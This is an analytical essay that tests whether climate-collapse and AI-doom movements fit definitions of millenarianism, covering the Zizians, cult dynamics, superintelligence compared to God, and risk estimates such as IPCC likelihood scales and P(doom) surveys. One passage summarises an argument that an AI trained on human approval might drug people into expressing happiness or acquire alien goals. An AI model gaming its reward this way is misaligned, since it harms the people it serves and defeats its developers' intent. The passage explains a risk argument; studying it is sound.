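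The Zizians are by far the most notorious, and much of what people say about them is still a matter for the courts. According to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press report from early 2026, authorities tie the group to six deaths since 2022:

- One member died during an attack on a Californian landlord, Curtis Lind, in 2022.
- Lind himself died in 2025, and prosecutors have charged another member with killing him.
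- A border agent and a member died in a shoot-out in Vermont a few days later.
- The parents of a member, Michelle Zajko, died of gunshot wounds at their home in Pennsylvania at the end of 2022.

Seven members were then in jail in three states, awaiting trial. One has since got out on bail (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026). Keays (2026) reported in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* that Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko in June with murdering her parents, which she had denied in a letter to the press. Fenton (2026) reported in November that Ziz LaSota, the group's alleged leader, will represent herself in a federal gun case.

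Brennan attributes the violence to the Zizians' obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, rather than to fear of AI. Their version held that one should always escalate when threatened, and they had argued for it long before the violence began. The man accused of killing Lind seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so his actions are hard to attribute to a leader's control. Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, because it has no former members to interview. The group's beliefs about veganism and gender were at least as visibly important to it as its beliefs about AI.

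Brennan also argues that people who think AI will soon cause extinction will find it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, but most of them lack the skills for AI research or policy. They may join any project that seems to help, and the unlucky ones end up in a group that spends ten hours at a stretch analysing its members' motives. Zizians and Leverage researchers both felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said that when every action has cosmic meaning, small things seem very big and big things seem about the same size. An argument over the dishes can then feel as momentous as a gunfight with the police.

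So believing they had a special task harmed people when the task involved no practical work. Leverage's better teams had practical projects, such as launching a cryptocurrency, while its worst teams worked on each other's minds. At Benton House, where Blume believed that the future of the reachable universe depended on him, people learned to drive and got jobs.

The violent fringe is tiny. The Associated Press report names nine Zizians, living and dead. Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports that 2,565 people answered that year's community survey, or 285 for every named Zizian, and a voluntary survey misses many members. The other groups are harder to count, but Brennan calls them small as well. Six deaths is still a lot for a community of thousands, but all six come from one cluster, so they are a poor basis for estimating how dangerous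 rationalists are in general.

Writers disagree about how much the fringe reveals about the rest. Max Read (2025), in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, calls rationalism a breeding ground for cult-like groups. Leslie, in his newsletter The Ruffian, writes that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians but that the case isn't wholly anomalous. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting when they go wrong. Nobody has compared them with an equal number of churchgoers or start-up employees, so the suspicion could be right, though half a dozen groups does seem like a lot.

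### The air conditioner

Rationalists have worried about this for almost as long as they have existed. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), Yudkowsky began with press allegations that Wikipedia's senior administrators had become obsessed with banning critics. He argued that any group with an unusual goal, not just an encyclopedia, will drift towards hostility to outsiders and worship of leaders because its members are human, just as a house in summer warms up when the air conditioner stops. He thought that neither a noble goal nor calling the group rational would prevent this, and compared the label to hanging a sign that says "Cold!" on the house.

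He therefore thought the useful question was how cultish a group was, and where. His example was science, where journals may favour famous authors over unknown ones and some editors hide authors' names from reviewers to prevent this. One commenter on the post suggested that a group devoted to reason at least accepts a standard that critics can hold it to. Another replied that the group can redefine reason to exclude the critics' methods.

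The second reader was closer to what happened. Leverage and the Zizians both emerged among people who had access to this essay, and each group thought it had found a better way to reason. According to the essay, a warning sign wouldn't be enough. Brennan's more practical advice is to keep friends outside the group, keep work separate from housing and therapy, and distrust long chains of abstract reasoning, especially those that end in permission to hurt somebody.

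Many respectable groups are fairly cultish by Yudkowsky's measure. Surgeons have a private vocabulary, revered founders and an exhausting initiation, and they think most outsiders can't judge their work. Emmeline Pankhurst ran the militant suffragettes as a commander. In 1907 she scrapped her organisation's constitution. Dissenters left to found another organisation, and those who stayed treated prison as an honour. Her followers had a leader, a special task and a sharp line between themselves and everyone else, but they were still right that women should have the vote.

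The comparison with surgeons works less well for Yudkowsky. A surgeon whose patients keep dying eventually loses her colleagues' confidence, whatever her reputation. Yudkowsky argues that alignment offers no such correction, because the first serious failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone. If he is right, people have to judge much of the argument by reasoning alone, and the reasoner's reputation will count for more than it should. Experiments on existing models help only to the extent that those models resemble the ones he fears.

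### Who would be saved

A saved remnant is the part of the pattern that AI doom most clearly lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They make no exception for people who believed them. If governments stop the work in time, people who dismissed the warning will survive along with those who gave it.

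Thelot argues that salvation by technology would be "not collective but selective". Thelot describes the people who promise it as mostly Western men with libertarian and transhumanist values, who offer escapes from the body and the planet that only an elite could afford. Thelot adds that AI already treats people unequally, as when facial recognition misidentifies Black and brown faces. The worry that only an elite would benefit is reasonable, since rich people usually get expensive treatments first.

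However, it doesn't establish an elect of the religious kind, because anyone with enough money could buy an uploaded mind, whether or not they believed in the idea. Salvation can also be both "collective" and "selective", which Thelot supposes are opposites. The Taborites expected to be rescued as a group while everybody outside their towns perished. Thelot names Altman, Musk, Bostrom and Kurzweil as the visionaries here, but not Yudkowsky.

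Cryonics is a better example of selective salvation among rationalists. Its customers pay to have their bodies or brains frozen after death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. The Brain Preservation Foundation notes that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, whom it counts among LessWrong's founders, both publicly advocate it. People who believe in cryonics and sign up may live again when their neighbours don't. But cryonics is meant to overcome ordinary death. It presumably wouldn't save anyone from a machine that used up the Earth's matter, since that would include the frozen bodies and brains.

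### Concern outside both movements

Seeing these dangers does not require being an insider, since many outsiders worry about them too. Governments signed the United Nations climate convention a quarter of a century before Extinction Rebellion existed, and insurers now price the risk of floods and fires. Hundreds of prominent people in AI, many with no connection to LessWrong, signed a 2023 statement that the technology could cause human extinction.

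Yudkowsky and Soares have also found support among people who don't owe their careers to the rationalists. Fiona Hill, formerly of the White House National Security Council, calls their book serious in every respect in an endorsement on *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of the book's website. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised a president on national security, finds the book's case for expecting annihilation compelling. Publishers collect endorsements to sell books, so these two don't show how common such views are.

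Some people in both movements worry without expecting the worst. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, also endorsed the book. He doubts that AI development is on course to cause extinction, but thinks the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. Climate activists are divided too, and only a minority in Boucher's survey expected human extinction.

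## Redemption and supernatural power

Cohn traces the millenarian tradition to Jewish prophecies in which catastrophe is necessary for redemption. Famine, plague and war strike Israel, the sun and stars go dark, and God judges the faithless. The ordeal punishes the guilty and separates them from a "saving remnant", who then live in a Palestine that has become a new Eden. People who longed for that Eden could hardly want to avoid the catastrophe, because they knew of no other way to reach it.

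Some people believe that a disaster will bring redemption, while others hope for redemption by avoiding the disaster. A list of themes such as Thelot's six stages can make them look alike, because both groups fear a terrible event and hope for a wonderful future. They would respond differently if offered a way to prevent the disaster. A Taborite preacher would have to refuse, since accepting would also prevent the kingdom he expects to follow. A person who expects a good world only if the disaster never happens would accept immediately.

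### Life after collapse

Some collapsologists might hesitate over the button. In *Another End of the World is Possible*, Servigne, Stevens and Chapelle (2021) treat the threat of collapse as established and ask how people can live with it emotionally and spiritually. One chapter is called "Growing up and settling down". In the foreword, the philosopher Dominique Bourg tells readers to prepare for a world that "we would choose to rebuild, on new principles".

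That sounds like the start of a millennium, and Earth First! also expected its golden age to follow a collapse. But Bourg doesn't promise that any of the new worlds will be perfect, and he says they will depend on the connections people make and on how well they imagine the near future. The bookseller NHBS is just as cautious in its description of *Another End of the World is Possible*, writing that "perhaps" it will be possible to regenerate life from the ruins. Bourg directs the accusation instead at the modern faith in progress and growth, which in his view promised a paradise on earth.

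Servigne and colleagues give some idea of what they would keep when they write that the Covid-19 lockdowns let people tell essentials, such as health, food, love and mutual aid, from trivial things, such as stock market speculation and Formula One. A society with more mutual aid and fewer trivial things might well be more pleasant than the present one, but Cohn's definition excludes mere improvements.

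Their preface also raises a more troubling question, whether people need to wish for a breakdown of the social order to avoid a greater collapse of the Earth's living systems. They add that this question becomes more relevant every year. Anyone who answers yes would refuse to cancel the social breakdown. That is alarming, because such a breakdown could kill a great many people, and those who wish for one have little reason to help prevent it. But they would be hoping to limit a loss, without supposing that the breakdown itself would improve life, so their hope isn't millenarian. Nor does Servigne seem to prefer collapse to reform. Huck's *The world is ending*, an interview with him, describes collapsologists as thinking that collapse is all but inevitable "unless we mend our ways".

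Bendell expects even less from collapse. His 2018 paper on Deep Adaptation proposes resilience, relinquishment and restoration. Resilience means working out what people most want to keep. Relinquishment means giving up whatever would make matters worse, such as homes on vulnerable coasts. Restoration means bringing back older habits that could help, such as eating with the seasons and playing without electricity. He later added reconciliation, which involves making peace with other people and with death. Some of this might improve people's lives, but they could do nearly all of it without a collapse, so they would lose nothing by pressing the button.

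Other writers do hope for redemption through disaster, but not for people. In Breakthrough Journal, Taylor Dotson, who studies science and technology, observes that in stories of ecological doom, typically only nature is redeemed. Servigne and colleagues were impressed by how quickly wildlife recovered during the lockdowns, and animals might do well if industry stopped for good. But in Cohn's definition the faithful enjoy salvation as a group, whereas animals would benefit without believing in anything.

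*Theories of Global Collapse* quotes the Swedish sociologists Carl Cassegård and Håkan Thörn, who argue that fear of catastrophe long mobilised the environmental movement more than dreams of utopia did. Many people outside the movement also expect collapse. In a February 2020 poll that Servigne and colleagues cite, 65 per cent of French respondents and 56 per cent of British ones thought that Western civilisation as we know it would soon collapse. If expecting collapse were enough to make someone millenarian, most people in both countries would be millenarian.

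### The good future in AI doom

AI doom writers would avert the catastrophe without hesitating if they could, and the worldwide halt they want on AI development is in effect an attempt to do so. In the summary on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the default outcome is lethal but that people can still prevent the creation of superintelligence. In their view, any good future depends on preventing it.

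People who worry about AI often describe how good a future with AI could be, and extinction would do nothing to bring that future about. *Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the possible benefits while acknowledging the risks, and encourages readers to dream about the future they hope for.

Avoiding the disaster wouldn't bring in the good future by itself, either. If governments stopped the development of superintelligence tomorrow, Stop AI's members would have what they campaigned for, but people would still get cancer and go to war. Yudkowsky hopes for much more, but a halt would only give people time to look for it. This falls short of Wojcik's avertive millennialism. The category better fits any alignment researchers who think that one aligned superintelligence would remove the danger and perfect human life.

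In the AI debate, the people who support redemption through disaster are among the doom writers' opponents. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, goes back to the twentieth-century Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought that technological civilisation was building a planetary mind and that completing it would require "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Moynihan finds the same idea among some accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible and at the extreme would welcome the replacement of humans by machines. He suspects they are often seeking notoriety. Any who mean it would refuse the button, and in that respect they are closer to the Taborites than PauseAI is, though the Taborites expected to live to enjoy the new world.

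### Apocalypse and extinction

In a 2020 history of the idea of human extinction, Moynihan argued that the idea is modern and distinct from religious apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order by punishing the wicked, rewarding the faithful, and revealing that even suffering had a purpose. Extinction ends that order because it removes the creatures who care about justice and leaves a physical universe with no tendency to put anything right.

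On this account, people couldn't fear extinction until they changed their minds about where value comes from. Someone who believes that goodness is part of the structure of the universe can't easily imagine it vanishing along with one species. Moynihan, in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, writes that in ancient mythologies, the universe never carries on without people and the world never ends without a moral lesson. Once people thought that values depended on living minds, they could worry about losing all values at once and see a reason to prevent it.

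The distinction is a strong reason not to treat Yudkowsky and Soares as heirs of Revelation, since the ending they predict would vindicate nobody, including them. It is less useful for climate collapse. In Bendell's forecast, some people survive and go on arguing about justice, so it is neither an apocalypse in Moynihan's sense nor an extinction. A writer can also mix the two ideas by predicting an extinction and describing it as what humanity deserves.

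Moynihan still thinks that extinction and apocalypse are different ideas, but he now believes that religious expectations can distort how people think about extinction. He draws on Blumenberg, who held that the expectations a religion creates can outlast belief in it. Moynihan's example is Bertrand Russell, an atheist who lamented that the eventual death of the universe would cancel out all human effort. Moynihan suggests that only someone who still half expected eternity would feel cheated by this prospect.

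Moynihan includes himself in the criticism, because his book ended by speculating about a final triumph of intellect over nature. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, also criticizes the ending, objecting that Moynihan calls "bioenhancement" the pathway to the future without once using the word "eugenics" in the book's 424 pages.

In AI, Moynihan finds the distortion in the hope that an aligned superintelligence would answer every question and bring history to a happy end, as Christians expected the millennium to do. He thinks history would continue, because people would keep revising their values and because, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, some great goods can't exist together. That seems right, but it has more to do with how good the good outcome would be than with how likely the bad one is. The deaths of eight billion people would be a catastrophe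 even if the alternative were an ordinary future full of disagreements. The distortion can cause recklessness as well as alarm. It is probably most dangerous in people who think perfection is close, since they may accept a large risk of extinction to reach it.

### Superintelligence and omnipotence

Cohn's fifth criterion is that redemption comes by miracle. In 1535, during the siege of Münster, the Anabaptist king Jan Bockelson promised his starving subjects that God would turn the cobblestones into bread. Cohn writes that many believed him and wept when the stones did not change. The main writers in the climate collapse and AI doom movements expect no such miracle, but superintelligence can look like a god.

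Moynihan compares superintelligence with the God of late medieval theology. Some medieval thinkers held that everything in the universe had a reason to be exactly as it was. Others objected that this left God no freedom to have acted differently. The objection began in the Ash'arite school of Islamic theology and reached its most radical form among Franciscans such as William of Ockham. In defending God's freedom, they imagined an agent that could manipulate matter and minds without limit, and whose actions people could not predict from any human idea of goodness. They distinguished God's ordered power, which is what God has chosen to do, from God's absolute power, which is everything God could do. Moynihan likens this to the distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He adds that some historians think fear of such a God drove Descartes to look for something he could be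 certain of.

God's absolute power and an unaligned superintelligence are frightening for the same reason, which is that nothing guarantees such immense power will be used for good. But absolute and ordered power belong to the same God, who chooses his own limits. An aligned and an unaligned superintelligence would be two different machines, and the difference would come from how people had built them. People could also try to improve a superintelligence through better engineering or prevent it by treaty, neither of which is possible with God.

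The comparison also leaves out physics. An omnipotent God can suspend the laws of nature, whereas a superintelligence would be manufactured and would have to obey them. It would need chips and electricity, and its signals couldn't travel faster than light. However intelligent it was, it couldn't predict whether it would rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year, because tiny measurement errors grow too quickly. Some of its plans would also have to wait for cells to divide or concrete to set.

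These limits wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. People wiped out the dodo within about a century of finding it, without supernatural power, and a machine could be far more capable than people without being omnipotent. Doom writers go wrong if they answer every proposed safeguard by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it. That treats its power as unlimited, so no evidence about chips or laboratories can count against the argument. Critics can check the argument if the writer names a particular route, such as an engineered virus, and says what it would require.

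In Cohn's definition the supernatural agent saves the faithful, so the superintelligence that doom writers fear would not fit even if it had the powers of a god, because it kills everyone. Optimistic forecasts fit the definition better. Lagerkvist and colleagues observe that the saviour in AI prophecy can be either the technology itself or the engineers who alone can interpret it. Wessinger's looser definition requires only a superhuman agent, which a superintelligence is by definition. People who expect one to save everybody from disease and death would therefore qualify even if they expect no miracle, but people who expect it to kill them would not.

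### Nature as judge

Collapse writers don't predict a superintelligence, but some come close to giving nature God's role as judge. Dotson argues in Breakthrough Journal that Gaia has replaced God in apocalyptic environmentalism, and he sums up the doomists' reasoning as "because we are ecologically fallen, the world must fall". Gaia was the Greek goddess of the earth, and the scientist James Lovelock borrowed her name for his theory that living things and their surroundings regulate the planet together. The title of his 2006 book, *The Revenge of Gaia*, probably encouraged religious readings.

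One of Dotson's examples is Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up*, which has much the same plot as a 1936 play by Jura Soyfer. A comet is heading for the Earth, and nearly everyone is too stupid or corrupt to listen to the scientists who have seen it. McKay wanted the film to make people put the climate first, but Dotson thinks it mainly offers the pleasure of watching humanity get what it deserves. He may be right about the tone, but in the plot the comet was already on its way, and people die because they failed to stop it, not because it was sent to punish them.

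The climate case calls for the same distinction between a consequence and a punishment. Lung cancer is a consequence of smoking, but it isn't a punishment in the way that a fine for smoking on a train is. Saying that a smoker deserved cancer treats the disease as a kind of fine, and writers who call floods the planet's revenge make the same confusion. The God of the Jewish prophecies separates the guilty from the faithful, but warming does much of its damage in countries that have burned very little coal or oil, and floods damage homes regardless of how much their owners have emitted.

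Bourg comes closer to the older idea when he writes in the foreword to Servigne and colleagues that the catastrophe "has a moral nature before it takes physical form". But his example is political. He thinks leaders who stir up fear and hatred, above all Donald Trump, destroy the fellow-feeling societies need, and that this happens before the physical damage arrives. Historians could investigate whether societies become fragile in that way, and the theory doesn't depend on nature judging anyone.

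### Good and evil

Millenarian movements also tend to divide humanity into saints and devils. In *Millenarism*, Talmon gives the example of the Judean Desert Sect, which saw history as a war between the sons of light and the sons of darkness. Lagerkvist and colleagues quote the scholar Lorenzo DiTommaso's definition of apocalypticism, which divides reality between two irreducible forces, usually good and evil. Merely having opponents, as every election campaign does, falls well short of this definition.

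Some climate activists come close to seeing a struggle between good and evil. The "Green Apocalypse" has the fossil fuel lobby as its villain, and Dotson complains of a politics of good and evil that blames capitalism or materialism and loses sight of practical difficulties, such as where to put wind farms. He adds that some critics of environmentalism likewise treat those who want to shrink the economy as enemies of progress. Extinction Rebellion, however, has a principle against blaming and shaming, because it holds that the system is toxic but no individual is at fault. Its members surely break this rule sometimes, but a sect that believed it was at war with evil people would have no reason to adopt it.

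Doom writers don't think of the machine as evil, unlike Satan, who is supposed to know what is good and oppose it. Bostrom's paperclip maker has no malice toward anyone, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains how Yudkowsky and Soares think training could produce a similar danger. Developers can't directly give an AI a desire to help people, so they train it by methods such as rewarding it when people express approval. With more power, it might discover that it could get the same result by drugging people into expressing happiness. Or the training might leave it with some stranger preference, as far from human flourishing as sucralose, an artificial sweetener, is from sugar.

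Yudkowsky and Soares don't divide the builders into good and evil either. The "anyone" in their title includes careful companies and democratic governments, and they expect the builders to die with everybody else. If the struggle were between good and evil, it would matter who built superintelligence first, but people who want to beat China to it make that argument more often than people who want to stop. Doomers and accelerationists are often the same people, as Lagerkvist and colleagues point out, even though the dispute between the two camps can sound like a religious war. Altman wrote in 2022 that people could cure all diseases and colonise space, and in 2023 he signed the statement on extinction.

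### Without the miracle

The absence of supernatural help from both movements' beliefs is a weak defence against the charge, because Cohn didn't require it of secular movements and ended his book with modern revolutionaries. The British Academy's memoir *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn* describes the book as relating the apocalyptic beliefs of Nazis and Communists to medieval heresy. Talmon's definition formally covers only religious movements, but she calls secular revolutionary ones "semireligious". CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) explicitly includes secular movements, especially those that draw implicitly on religious themes.

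Without the miracle, the definition still requires a salvation that is collective, earthly, imminent and total. Communists who thought in 1917 that revolution would soon abolish class throughout the world meet all four conditions. So do Nazis who believed in the thousand-year Reich, which the party proclaimed at its 1934 Nuremberg rally. The anarchist peasants of nineteenth-century Andalusia, who Talmon says rose about once every ten years, are another good case. Kurzweil's followers and the early Earth First! arguably qualify too.

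A Marxist who expects the classless society in some distant century no longer meets the condition of imminence. Trade unions do not meet the condition of totality, because they seek higher wages rather than perfection. Cohn himself contrasted the practical gains that workers won through unions and parliaments with fantasies of a final struggle. Extinction Rebellion's demands and PauseAI's proposed treaty do not meet the condition of totality either, because they also aim at less than perfection.

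Critics can still classify these groups as millenarian by dropping the requirement of perfection too, but the definition then covers much ordinary public policy. In 1967 the World Health Organization set out to eradicate smallpox worldwide within ten years, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Its campaign would meet the looser definition because it sought a deliverance that was collective, earthly and imminent.

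## Prophecy and risk estimate

Scientists can roughly estimate the chance that an asteroid will cause a global catastrophe without being called millenarian. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, explains how. Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they know how quickly impacts become rarer as they get bigger, and they can extend the trend to sizes nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide.

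People who warn about the climate or AI often answer the charge of millenarianism by saying that they are estimating a risk, as astronomers do with asteroids. The strongest version of this reply is that a risk estimate includes a mechanism, a period and a probability. Anyone who gives one accepts that the harm may not happen, and changes the number when the evidence changes. If astronomers tracked every large asteroid and found none on course for the Earth, they would cut their estimate of the chance of an impact this century to almost nothing.

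In Breakthrough Journal, Dotson writes that failed predictions of this kind should make people rethink their theories, whereas prophecies are "never falsified, just reinterpreted". He doesn't think hedging is enough to avoid the comparison with prophecy. David Wallace-Wells hedges his scientific claims with "would" and "might" in the book version of *The Uninhabitable Earth*, but in Dotson's view thousands of alarming maybes add up to a kind of certainty. That complaint is fair wherever a writer lists frightening possibilities without saying how likely each one is.

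### Jonah's forty days

Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days and, as far as the Bible records, offered them no way to prevent it. When they repented and God spared them, Jonah was so angry that he asked to die. In the Book of Jeremiah, God explicitly promises to relent if a nation he has threatened gives up its evil ways. Biblical prophets, then, could also accept that the harm they predicted might not happen.

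The Jewish philosopher Martin Buber defined prophets by this openness. In *Prophecy, apocalyptic, and the historical hour*, Buber (1957) contrasted the prophet, who speaks to people with a real choice to make, with the apocalyptic writer, who describes a future that nobody can change. According to *Between Prophecy and Apocalypse*, a study of socialist ideas about the end of history, he considered socialists who tried to renew society through voluntary communities prophetic. He considered Marxists apocalyptic because they trusted in grand historical tendencies and predestined revolutionaries.

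By this standard Extinction Rebellion and PauseAI are prophetic, since both tell people that the outcome depends on what they do. Bendell is apocalyptic about collapse, though not about how much people will suffer in it. Buber preferred the prophets, so he would hardly have meant the word as an accusation. But his distinction concerns what the audience can do. It does not address how the speaker knows about the danger, which Jonah learned from God.

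The philosopher Hans Jonas defended secular alarm on similar grounds in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so it is unjust to mock them when things turn out all right, because their warnings may be the reason.

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, whose idea of the doomsayer Seagrave applied to Extinction Rebellion, argues that people fail to act on a coming disaster because they don't believe what they already know, and that more research won't help. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on how the IPCC words its findings, opens with his remark that uncertainty is "at most an alibi". His argument conflicts with the probabilistic reply. A forecaster who says "10 per cent" thinks the number makes the warning more honest, while Dupuy would worry that listeners will hear a 90 per cent chance of being fine and do nothing.

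Jonas and Dupuy also make it hard to show that a doomsayer was wrong, because a disaster would confirm the warning and the lack of one could be credited to it. The leader of the Church Universal and Triumphant used this reasoning in 1990, when she credited her members' prayers with preventing a Soviet nuclear attack. Sometimes people can check whether a warning worked. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases, and instruments have since measured less of them in the air. No similar measurement can test the claim about the prayers. The chemists had proposed a mechanism, which let others trace the path from the warning to the result and would have done so even if the chemists had never offered a probability.

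### Likely, very likely, virtually certain

The IPCC has gone further than any other body in turning warnings into graded estimates. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules, which the IPCC kept for its sixth report. Authors must assess "confidence" and "likelihood" separately. Confidence, which is not a probability, describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Likelihood is the probability of an event, on a scale that runs from "virtually certain" (at least 99 per cent) through "very likely" (at least 90 per cent) and "likely" (at least 66 per cent) down to "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1 per cent). Authors should give the likelihood of an event only when their confidence in it is high or very high.

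Sea level rise over this century is in the highest class of certainty, according to *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021), by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. The institute complains that some politicians and advocates treat every other effect of climate change as equally certain, which the certainty scales are meant to prevent.

Other rules deal with the habits of groups, and a sect that adopted them would soon find it hard to remain a sect. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, because people who discuss a question together tend to converge and become overconfident. They also suggest reporting both the chance of death and the chance of survival, since a 10 per cent chance of death sounds worse than a 90 per cent chance of survival.

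The IPCC's wording can be very exact. At the 2021 session where governments approved the first part of its sixth report line by line, a German delegate asked why it was only "virtually certain", and not a fact, that land would go on warming more than the ocean. The authors answered that natural variability could hide the difference for a while. Other delegates used demands for precision to obstruct. *Uncertainty* describes how Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to the word "unequivocally" and kept demanding numbers, which slowed the meeting and cast doubt on statements that were hard to quantify. Dupuy's alibi is a fair description of that tactic.

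Calibration can also make a warning too weak. The IPCC's 2007 report left rapid ice flow out of its assessment of the polar ice sheets and only noted the omission. A town that built its sea wall to the middle of the published range would not have known how much higher the water might rise.

### What became of earlier climate projections

Climate projections are now old enough to check. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observations, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

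But a projection can fail because the modeller misunderstood the climate or because people burned more or less fuel than the modeller assumed. The climate scientists therefore also checked how much warming each model produced for a given amount of "forcing", the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences. On that test, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. For example, two of the three scenarios that James Hansen's team published in 1988 had projected too much warming, but both passed once Hausfather and colleagues accounted for the actual forcing.

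This is an impressive record, though not all of it is due to good physics. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and the two mistakes partly cancelled out. Errors may also have offset each other in the sea-level projections. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that in 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over thirty years, and that the sea rose by 9. Yet the IPCC had underestimated melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something else.

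The newest climate models did worse than the older ones over the long run. In a December 2025 Skeptical Science article, *Comparing climate models with observations*, Zeke Hausfather writes that on average they warm about 25 per cent faster than the world has since 1970. The IPCC noticed the problem before its sixth report came out and adjusted its projections downwards. Since about 2010, however, the world has warmed faster than most of the older models projected, and Hausfather thinks it is too early to tell how much of that will last.

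Modellers have also revised the emissions they feed into their models. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* reports that the highest of the new scenarios leads to 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7 °C for the highest of the previous set. The scientists who designed the scenarios, quoted by bne IntelliNews, attribute the reduction to cheaper renewables, the arrival of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. They also raised the bottom of the range because they no longer think the world can avoid overshooting 1.5 °C. Followers of a failed prophecy revise it too, usually by moving the date, but they seldom conclude that both their best and their worst case were wrong.

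Despite the change, WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, the official summary, warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

The new scenarios also help settle how much credit alarmists deserve when a predicted disaster becomes less likely. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* compares the old worst case with the path implied by current policies, which is about 1.7 °C cooler. Only about 0.7 °C of that difference came from policy and technology. The rest exists because the old worst case was never a sensible guess at what would happen without them. Campaigners who say their warnings worked can claim credit for some of the 0.7 °C.

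### Bendell's certainty

These successes concern temperature and sea level. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting how whole societies respond to warming, so the models' accuracy doesn't make Bendell's prediction of societal collapse more credible.

In his 2018 paper, Bendell names mechanisms but gives no date by which he could be shown to be wrong. His three grades of likelihood, from "inevitable" collapse to "possible" extinction, resemble the IPCC's language, but he attaches no numbers to them.

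Calling collapse "inevitable" is a stronger claim than the highest term on the IPCC's likelihood scale, and it would need very strong support. Suppose that collapse requires warming to ruin harvests, the ruined harvests to break the food trade, and governments to fail to cope. If each step is 90 per cent likely once the one before it has happened, the whole chain is about 73 per cent likely. Other routes to collapse would raise the overall probability, but they would have to cover nearly every case in which this chain fails before anyone could call collapse inevitable.

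Scientists' Warning objects that Bendell's paper manages to appear "not only rigorous and scientific, but revelatory". Bendell published it himself after a journal rejected it, and readers have downloaded it more than 450,000 times. The rejection helps make him look like a man telling a truth that the authorities won't hear, though it doesn't prove the paper wrong.

The movement that Bendell described in 2020 also includes people who think collapse is likely but not inevitable. Only they are making a rough risk estimate. A defender of Deep Adaptation could answer that emotional and practical preparation is worthwhile whichever group is right. That seems reasonable, but the defender would be giving up the claim that made the paper famous, which is that collapse is inevitable.

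### From 0.1 to 25 per cent

AI researchers do give numbers, but these vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

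In a larger survey in 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause the disaster, so it can't be more probable than the disaster itself. The difference in wording seems to have doubled the median estimate. Both the survey and the tournament are old for a field that moves this fast.

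Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics gave a probability of 0.1 per cent and a group of worried people gave 25 per cent. He thinks part of the trouble is that a single probability mixes chance with ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 17 per cent, because one face is known to have one, and could be as high as 67 per cent if all three unseen faces have stars too. A person who goes by the visible faces alone would say 33 per cent.

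An estimate of a 25 per cent chance of disaster could come from someone who has weighed abundant evidence and found three-quarters of it reassuring, or from someone who has a tiny scrap of evidence for disaster, three tiny scraps against it and no idea about the other 99.6 per cent. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is on each side. The IPCC does something similar when it separates confidence from likelihood.

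Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a probability of extinction by a certain year. They are almost certain that superintelligent AI would cause extinction if somebody built it, because training produces unintended goals, but they don't claim the same certainty that somebody will build it. Their claim is prophetic in Buber's sense, since the whole purpose of their book is to persuade people not to build it.

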